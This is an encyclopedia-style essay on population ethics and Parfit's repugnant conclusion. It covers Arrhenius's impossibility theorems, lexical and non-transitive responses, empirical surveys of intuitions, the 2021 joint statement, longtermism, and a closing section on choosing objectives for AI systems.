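- **General non-extreme priority.** A slight loss to one person, however badly off, is acceptable if enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
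- **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak quality addition.** Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Weak quality addition rules out the very repugnant conclusion, and goes slightly further because it allows for people who exist either way.

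Two of the conditions, non-elitism and the priority condition, mention only a slight loss to one person, but Arrhenius applies them repeatedly in his lemmas. Using non-elitism, one person and one small step at a time, he shows that any number of people may fall from excellent lives to drab ones, provided that enough people below them rise. Repeated use of the priority condition shows that any number of people may fall from drab lives into torment, provided that enough others rise to excellence. In a further lemma, he combines this result with weak quality addition to show that, for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any large enough number of lives barely worth living.

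The proof then goes round in a circle. Let 1, 2 and 3 all be welfare levels barely above zero.

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| A vast crowd, all at 3 | |
| A smaller group at 3 and some excellent lives | The lemma about excellent additions |
| The same people, but some of those at 3 now have excellent lives and the rest are in torment | General non-extreme priority |
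| All the excellent lives, with a vast crowd at 1 in place of the people in torment | Weak non-sadism |
| As many people as in the original crowd, all at 1 or 2 | Non-elitism |

By transitivity, the population at welfare level 1 or 2 is at least as good as the population at level 3. But everyone in the first population is worse off, so by egalitarian dominance that population is worse.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), gave much shorter proofs of all six theorems and found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of this one. Arrhenius's condition lets the number of terrible lives depend on who else exists, but his proof then adds more excellent lives to the background, so the original number may no longer be the right one. Setting the number of terrible lives before choosing the background repairs the proof. This makes the condition slightly stronger but hardly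 less plausible.

The theorem does not assume a complete ranking, so a parity theorist must now reject one of the conditions outright. One could say, for instance, that adding the excellent lives is merely *not worse* than adding lives of torment together with a crowd of drab lives, but this is a weak defence of excellence. Arrhenius also compares his result with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. The standard remedy for Arrow's problem is to allow comparisons between different people's welfare, but Arrhenius's theorem holds even if all such comparisons are available.

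### Goods that small steps cannot reach

In a 1986 essay, Parfit described life in Z as Muzak and potatoes. He suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could be a change for the worse even if people benefited on balance. This is a form of perfectionism, and it resembles the lexical superiority he defended in 2016. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, and later Erik Carlson showed that a view of this kind can escape the sixth theorem.

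Arrhenius's lemmas assume that a finite number of slight changes can connect any two levels of welfare, a condition called finite fine-grainedness. A case from the philosopher Roger Crisp casts doubt on it. A soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which feels mild pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same slight amount, yet many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

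Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, describes Lexical Totalism, a simple theory that fits this judgement. It represents a person's welfare by two numbers, the first for higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and the second for lower goods such as mild pleasure. The theory adds up each kind separately across the population and uses the lower goods only to break ties. If each of the 10 people in A has (1, 0) and each of the 2,000 people in Z has (0, 1), then A scores (10, 0) and Z scores (0, 2,000). A is better, and adding more such people to Z would not change that.

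This theory satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions, because on this view a slight loss never affects the higher goods. Enough gains elsewhere can make up for a slight loss of pleasure, but no series of slight losses reduces a life like Haydn's to one like an oyster's. The lemma used to get from excellent lives to drab ones therefore fails. The levelling in the two-step proof also loses its appeal, since it would mean giving up ten lives like Haydn's to make 1,990 oyster-like lives a little longer.

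An obvious reply is that love, autonomy and meaning come in degrees, so a slight loss of any of them is a slight loss of welfare. Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all. Others suggest that an excellent life needs several goods together, so losing one does great damage. *Repugnance without Mere Addition* by Tomi Francis, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, argues against such sudden drops in welfare. Any life can be changed repeatedly by making one second of it slightly more painful or adding one more second. Enough of these changes turn even the best life into a very long one of constant agony. Severe pain may make friendship impossible, but slightly less severe pain would already have made it nearly impossible. This makes a sudden drop hard to believe in, though it does not prove that there is none.

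Thornley thinks we can leave that question open, because we are never certain which population a choice will produce. Suppose we could improve the lives of a thousand oysters by adding one in a million to the risk that one person lives like the oyster instead of like Haydn. If that is acceptable, we can do it again with another thousand. After a million rounds the loss is certain, and a billion oysters have benefited. So if enough small benefits can make up for each tiny increase in risk, transitivity implies that enough of them can make up for the whole loss, and the theorem holds again. The argument would still work if each increase were far smaller than one in a million.

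If we extend Lexical Totalism to risky choices by taking expected values, it rules out the first trade. A lexical theorist can keep the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but must then give more weight to a negligible risk to one excellent life than to benefits to any number of other people.

*Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (Baker 2025) describes a problem that arises even without risk. It affects views on which some number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living, but bad lives are treated in the ordinary additive way. Enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any given number of slightly bad ones, so those excellent lives can outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. For any number of people in torment, some number of slightly bad lives would be worse. A fixed number of excellent lives can therefore outweigh the torment of any number of people.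 Lexical Totalism avoids this conclusion by giving the worst lives lexical weight too, but it still counts one excellent life together with ten trillion slightly bad ones as a good population.

Another common objection to lexical views concerns a series of lives that get gradually worse. On these views, somewhere in the series, either one life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or the ranking is radically incomplete. But Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that views on which quantity can always make up for quality face an analogous dilemma. The arguments from risk and from torment seem to be better reasons to doubt lexical views.

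### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin, starting in 1987, and Stuart Rachels, starting in 1998, questioned whether "better than" is transitive. If it is not, one can consistently hold that the mixed population in the two-step proof is better than A, that Z is better than the mixed population, and that A is better than Z.

Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so on his view it cannot be dropped. Arrhenius is inclined to agree, but his main reply does not depend on this. He has reconstructed his theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without using transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available choice is wrong, rather than a contradiction in the ranking. Dropping transitivity therefore lets us keep our judgements but not act on them. Temkin himself suggested that arguments like his might amount to "a frontal assault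 on the intelligibility of consequentialist reasoning".

Francis adds a practical argument against ranking populations in a circle. Someone who does so would pay a little to move from A to the mixed population, a little more to reach Z, and more again to get back to A. They can avoid this only by letting their preferences depend on something besides the options still open, such as earlier choices. But then they will sometimes have to pass over a population they rank higher, and may end up choosing Z over A after all.

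### An impossibility without mere addition

Francis argues that people who reject mere addition already have a reason to deny weak non-sadism, even though it looks undeniable. To avoid the paradox, they must hold that adding enough lives barely worth living can make even a splendid population worse than Z. But a population of trillions of splendid lives and a few terrible ones is plausibly not worse than Z. If so, adding the terrible lives does less harm than adding the lives barely worth living, which weak non-sadism rules out.

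Francis's Additive Impossibility Result uses a condition that such people can accept, which is only that some large population of terrible lives is worse, *on its own*, than any population of lives worth living. Critical-level views violate even this condition, as in the case of the ten people in torment and the 123 people at 1. But Francis strengthens the condition against repugnance, so that adding some number of excellent lives must be better than adding terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones, whoever else exists. The other conditions closely resemble Arrhenius's, except that Francis assumes only that improvements never run in a circle, which is weaker than transitivity.

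The proof starts with a vast population of lives barely worth living. The first step makes most of these people very slightly better off but gives a minority bad lives. The second replaces the slightly better-off majority and part of the minority with a group of excellent lives. The third lowers the excellent lives and raises the remaining bad ones until everyone has the same life, still not worth living. This counts as an improvement because the people with bad lives far outnumber the rest. The first two steps also count as improvements, yet the lives were all worth living at the start and are all bad at the end.

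Francis would give up the condition against repugnance, and so accept a form of the very repugnant conclusion. The reason is the opening move, which lets tiny gains to enough people make up for torment for a few. If we allow such trades, we can turn Z into a better population that contains some torment, and anyone who ranks Z above A must rank that population above A too. Someone who accepts both the original repugnant conclusion and these trades must therefore also accept the very repugnant one, so Arrhenius gained less than he seemed to by replacing the first with the second.

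### Repugnance in every theory

The average view satisfies Francis's condition about terrible populations but fails the one about additions. Suppose that 1,000 people exist at −10 whatever we do. Adding 10,000 people at 1 raises the average to 0, while adding ten people at 100 raises it only to about −8.9. The average view therefore ranks adding the 10,000 drab lives higher. Ng's form with k at 0.9 gives the same ranking, with values of 0 and about −89.

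In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that standard definitions of the repugnant conclusion exclude such cases for no good reason. They show that once this and other restrictions are relaxed, every candidate ranking in population economics implies some instance of the conclusion. A commenter, Guillaume_Chauvat, was surprised that this might include views concerned only with suffering. One of the paper's authors replied that the main theorem does not cover views that count only lives with welfare below zero, but that a broader result in the paper does.

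Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas generalise cases like the one above in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They show that, when enough people exist whom our choices do not affect, many theories that do not simply add up welfare come to agree with some theory that does. On the average view, if N people have an average welfare of a, adding a much smaller number m at welfare w raises the average by about m(w − a)/N, so the view in effect becomes the critical-level view with a as its critical level. If everyone else is at −10 on average, each new person at 1 counts for 11 and each new person at 100 for 110, so ten drab lives are worth one excellent life, whereas on the total view it would take a hundred.

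A critic may still think that these cases differ from Parfit's. Parfit compared two whole worlds, one in which everyone flourishes and one in which nobody does. In the example above, no available world is good, and the average view favours adding the drab lives because they raise the average more. Someone who rejects Z because it has lost everything that makes life excellent need not have any view about which lives to add to a world of suffering. The average view's answer may be wrong for a different reason, which Parfit also gave, that how well the ancient Egyptians lived should not affect whether we have children.

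Francis argues the other side. Suppose we must choose between a future of excellent lives and a much larger drab one, and then learn that some aliens exist in a part of the universe we can never affect. It would be odd if their existence made the drab future less repugnant. That seems right, and it means the average view does not rule out the judgement Parfit wanted to avoid. But the average view implies the repugnant answer only in some circumstances, whereas the total view always implies it when the drab population is large enough. Under Lexical Totalism, the aliens count equally on both sides, so the excellent future is better whether or not they exist.

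## The case for accepting the conclusion, and its practical weight, 2002 to 2026

If every way of ranking populations has some consequence that is hard to accept, the repugnant conclusion may be the one we should accept. *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2002) and *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) both argue that it is.

Huemer supports benign addition, the first step of his proof, with what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle. Under this principle, one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. In benign addition the original people gain, and the newcomers would rather have a barely worthwhile life than none, so everyone has a self-interested reason to prefer the larger world.

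He also defends transitivity with an argument about pairs. Suppose four unrelated things rank in a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Having both P and R is then better than having both Q and S, because P beats Q and R beats S. But having Q and S is also better than P and R, because Q beats R and S beats P. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is a contradiction. A critic such as Temkin could still deny that the value of a pair depends on its parts in this simple way.

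None of this removes the feeling that Z is worse. Huemer grants that we sometimes know an argument is wrong without finding the flaw, as with Zeno's proof that nothing moves. But he thinks we should give up an intuition when it conflicts with firmer ones, when several independent arguments count against it, when no good theory explains it while a simple theory explains the opposite view, and when we can see how the mistake might arise. Most of the later debate is about this last condition.

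### Distrusting the intuition

When we compare A with Z, we may be imagining which life we would prefer to live. That ignores the extra people in Z, and whether they matter is what is in dispute. Tännsjö therefore suggests choosing instead between a small chance of living in A, with no existence otherwise, and the certainty of living in Z. If A has ten people and Z has 2,000, the choice might be between a 1-in-200 chance of a life at welfare 100 and a certain life at welfare 1. The gamble has an expected welfare of 0.5, so Z is the better bet. But this test treats never existing as equivalent to a life at zero, which already assumes much of the total view. Two of Tännsjö's critics, Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth, also found the probabilities arbitrary.

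Another suspicion is that we misjudge Z because we have trouble grasping large numbers. Huemer tells a joke about a man who panics on hearing that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relaxes when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five million. A billion lives feel much like a million, so our feelings about Z may hardly depend on how many people it contains.

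We are also bad at adding up small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, far more than most people guess. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to wear seat belts when psychologists told them the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of the risk per trip. We may similarly treat the small value of each life in Z as nothing, and so underestimate the total value of those lives.

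Finally, we may mistake lives that are slightly good for lives that are slightly bad. If we picture a life of only mild, uniform pleasure, we are likely to think it would be boring and meaningless, and so react badly to a life that was meant to be good.

Theron Pummer (2013) answers the argument about large numbers in *Intuitions about large number cases*. He discusses whether enough hangnails, each suffered by a different person, could be worse than one person's torture. He argues that saying no has decent intuitive support, which does not depend on our being able to grasp very large numbers. He thinks most of his argument also applies to the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case for distrusting such intuitions unconvincing, including the part that relies on psychological evidence. The best-known such evidence is that people offer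 about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

Difficulty imagining large numbers cannot fully explain why people prefer A. On the total view, Z is already better than A when it contains 1,001 people, who would fit in a concert hall. Anyone who still prefers the ten excellent lives may be rounding small values down or misjudging what a life at 1 is like, and these are the more serious objections to that preference.

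Huemer adds that we are biased towards people who already exist. In his example, Jon and Mary have two children and ask a friend whether to have a third, which would make them slightly worse off. The friend says it would be better not to. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if their third child, Sally, had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, although both compare the same two outcomes. But some of the outrage is surely about saying this in front of Sally.

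### Lives like ours

Tännsjö makes the bolder claim that affluent people in rich countries already have lives barely worth living. If so, the lives in Z that repel readers are something like their own.

Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that such lives could become much worse and still be worth living. He imagines a man who loses an arm and has to replace golf and tennis with chess and darts, which he enjoys much less. If his life had been barely worth living before, it should now be worse than nothing, which is hard to believe. Tännsjö replies that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were no worse once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that many people adapt, but people with mental illnesses to whom he had taught philosophy said their lives were significantly worse than before and still worth living.

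Petersen also finds "barely worth living" ambiguous. It can mean that each day is slightly good, in which case a long life may contain a lot of welfare. Or it can mean that the welfare in the whole life adds up to only slightly more than zero, which is what the repugnant conclusion requires. Such a life could be neutral except for one brief good moment, which would make it very different from a comfortable life in Scandinavia.

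Arrhenius argues that even if Tännsjö is right about our lives, the difference between A and Z remains. Suppose everyone alive today has very low positive welfare, and we can either add a huge number of people like us or make everyone now alive extremely well off. Arrhenius thinks the second is obviously better. But when Petersen compares giving his elderly father a drug that would make him very happy for another fifty years with having a child whose life would be as good as his own, he does not find it obvious that the drug is better.

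Tännsjö also replies that if our lives are like those in Z, we cannot imagine lives in A well enough to compare the two. Arrhenius answers that excellent lives are at least logically possible, and that Tännsjö accepts merely possible cases as tests. But Parfit had set aside Nozick's utility monster because we cannot imagine its life. If the people in A were so far above us that we could not imagine their lives either, Parfit's reasoning would make A a poor test too. So it matters whether our lives are like those in Z, and Petersen gives good reasons to think they are not.

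### What people say when asked

Philosophers on both sides appeal to common intuitions, and a few researchers have tried to measure them. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, gave participants questionnaires that asked them to choose between smaller, richer populations and larger, poorer ones. On average, participants were more likely to choose a population if it was larger. In another study, he asked people to rank populations of ten billion or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. 46 per cent of participants ranked the larger population as better when the lives were excellent, and 35 per cent did when the lives were good. These answers are hard to interpret, because income is not the same as welfare and some participants were worried about overpopulation.

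In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tried to control for such worries. They ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly recruited in the United States, and in several they told people to assume plenty of resources and several Earth-like planets. In one experiment, 157 people judged that adding a very happy person to a world of neutral lives would improve it about as much as adding a very unhappy person would make it worse. This counts against Narveson's claim that creating happy people is neutral, at least as a description of what most people think.

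In the experiment closest to the repugnant conclusion, Caviola and colleagues asked some participants to answer quickly and others to reflect. The final analysis included 461 participants. The experiment used a welfare scale from −100 to 100, and about half of the participants compared happy populations, rating each pair from 1 (the smaller, happier population) to 7 (the larger one).

| Larger population, compared with 1,000 people at 100 | Quick answers | After reflection |
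|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

People accepted a small loss of quality in return for a hundred times as many lives, but they resisted a large loss however many lives were added. Caviola and colleagues did not test lives at 1, but they think participants would probably reject Z.

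This result supports Parfit's side less than it appears to. A life at 50 on this scale is halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable, and a billion such lives contain half a million times as much welfare as the smaller population. People who still favour the 1,000 seem to give weight to average welfare in a far wider range of cases than Parfit wanted. The study also gives some support to Huemer's point about misunderstanding. The researchers recruited 622 people and excluded 159 who could not say what a welfare level of zero meant. Of those excluded, 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness.

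Another experiment, with 482 people in the final analysis, tested mere addition using Parfit's choice between A and A+. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 50, who lived too far away ever to meet them. On a similar scale, quick answers averaged 3.1, leaning against the addition, while answers after reflection averaged 3.9, close to "equally good". Participants also tended to think that adding 1,000 unhappy people at −90 to 1,000 at −100 was an improvement, as the average view implies. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms, people said it was bad for new unhappy people to exist even if they were less unhappy than average.

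These answers conflict with each other, so they cannot settle which population is better. They show that resistance to large, less happy populations is common outside philosophy, and that asking people to think harder weakens it without removing it. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, expected opinions about creating people to depend heavily on which other populations are available. In The Unjournal's second evaluation (2025), an anonymous reviewer objected that the utilitarian framing leaves out important parts of human flourishing. This is relevant because Parfit's own objection to Z was about the loss of love, art and knowledge, which a number on a happiness scale may not bring to mind. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, have since developed an experiment in which participants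 make allocations instead of rating populations.

### The statement of 2021

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers said that the field paid the conclusion too much attention. They included Tännsjö, Ng and Broome, as well as Hilary Greaves, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, three philosophers then at Oxford. They agreed on three claims:

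- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other features of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The group did not endorse the repugnant conclusion, the total view or any population policy. It took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour, or on whether the idea of a life worth living is well defined. Its members accepted the three claims for different reasons, and some rejected others' reasons. Some distrusted the intuition against the conclusion, some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for it, and others thought the conclusion never arises in practice or has no clear meaning.

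Zuber and colleagues also quote an article published in 2017, the year Parfit died, in which he called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a mistake, because we "cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". They concede that he might never have accepted their three claims. Even so, the remark is in tension with his 2016 paper, in which he resisted a strong argument largely because he found its conclusion implausible.

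Critics complained that the statement was more a petition than a piece of philosophy. They said it offered few new arguments and put pressure on others to defer to famous names, when thirty equally prominent people might disagree. Defenders answered that scientists often publish short joint letters, and that the arguments had been available for decades without changing the field's direction. The critics are right that a list of signatures is weak evidence about Z, particularly when the signatories disagree about why they signed. But the statement's first claim is modest, and a person can accept it while still considering the repugnant conclusion a serious objection to a theory that implies it.

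### Policy and the far future

One of the group's reasons was that the choice of theory may make little practical difference. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, develop this argument for climate policy. Population changes slowly, because today's children will grow up and have children. Even if birth and death rates moved immediately to levels that would eventually keep population steady, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower. Climate change lowers average welfare and may reduce the number of future people, so the average and total views both favour cutting emissions directly, as fast as politics allows.

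The two views may even agree that a larger future population would be better. The average view counts everyone who ever lives, and Budolfson and Spears expect future people to be better off than past people. Suppose 100 people lived in the past at a welfare level of 10 and 100 will live in the future at 50, for an average of 30. If 300 people live in the future at 45 instead, the average rises to about 36, even though each future person is worse off than in the first case.

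Two theories can agree about which option is best but disagree about how much better it is. This matters for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Longtermism is influential in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far at an average well-being of 20, and a trillion more will live at 50 if humanity survives. Survival would raise the average by about 27 points. With a thousand times as many future people, survival would raise the average by only about 30 points, but on the total view it would be a thousand times more valuable. Someone deciding how much to sacrifice now to prevent extinction needs to know which view is right.

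Greaves and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), argue that we can make such decisions without knowing which theory is true. They consider the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected moral value, weighting each theory by our confidence in it. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident in the average view and 1 per cent confident in the total view, and we set their scales so that A is worth 1,000 on both. Z is then worth 10 on the average view, which puts A ahead by 990, or about 980 after weighting. If Z contains 2,000 people, the total view puts Z ahead by 1,000, or 10 after weighting, so the rule selects A. But if Z contains 100,000 people, the total view puts it ahead by 99,000, or 990 after weighting, so the rule selects Z.

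When enough lives are at stake, this rule's verdict therefore depends on theories whose stakes keep growing with the population, even if we think them unlikely. These include critical-level views as well as the total view. If we split the last 1 per cent equally between the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, each person at welfare level 1 adds 1 on the total view and subtracts 9 on the critical-level view. More such people then make Z worse, and the compromise acts like a critical-level view with a threshold of 5. The argument therefore supports Z less than it first appears. It also needs an exchange rate between theories that measure value differently, and it makes the answers to the questions with the most at stake depend on a theory we almost certainly reject.

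MacAskill adopts a compromise of this kind in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular defence of longtermism. He is sympathetic to the total view but, being uncertain, recommends acting as if there were a low, positive critical level. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter at least as much as making survival more likely. On that view, even a rich and peaceful civilisation could lose much of its potential value through moral mistakes, possibly including one about population ethics. Budolfson and Spears's reassurance covers only the coming decades, so it does not address this long-term risk.

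### Objectives for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that nobody should give a powerful AI system a single fixed objective function. Such a function scores each outcome, and the system acts to get the highest score it can. Eckersley argued that any function of this kind would violate some strong moral conviction about populations. He preferred objectives that leave some comparisons between outcomes uncertain.

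The theorems alone do not justify Eckersley's caution. The total view is a consistent objective, and someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion may see nothing wrong with it. Leaving comparisons open does not remove the problem, since Arrhenius's sixth theorem does not require a complete ranking. And if a system spreads its confidence over several theories and maximises expected moral value, Greaves and Ord's argument implies that it will choose much as the total view or a critical-level view recommends whenever its choices affect enough lives. A better reason for caution, which does not depend on the theorems, is that careful people still disagree, so a system that acted irreversibly on one answer would be taking a great risk.

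AI developers now describe much of the behaviour they want from models in ordinary prose. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to present the main positions on contested moral questions fairly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty between ethical theories and for moral intuitions to count as evidence even when they resist systematic justification. By that standard, the intuition that Z is worse counts as evidence, but the constitution doesn't specify how much weight it should have. Neither document selects a population axiology, and both tell models not to undermine human oversight, so people would still have to choose one.

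Some writers still look for a formula. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethics for humans and AI systems in which a life's contribution depends partly on its distinctive connections to a community. If M barely happy strangers join N flourishing people, the strangers' combined contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M). This fraction never exceeds 1, so there is a limit to the value strangers can add, much as in Ng's formula. The proposal also makes the value of a good life depend partly on its ties to other people, and in Parfit's A+, where nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, the people on the far side have no ties to the original group.
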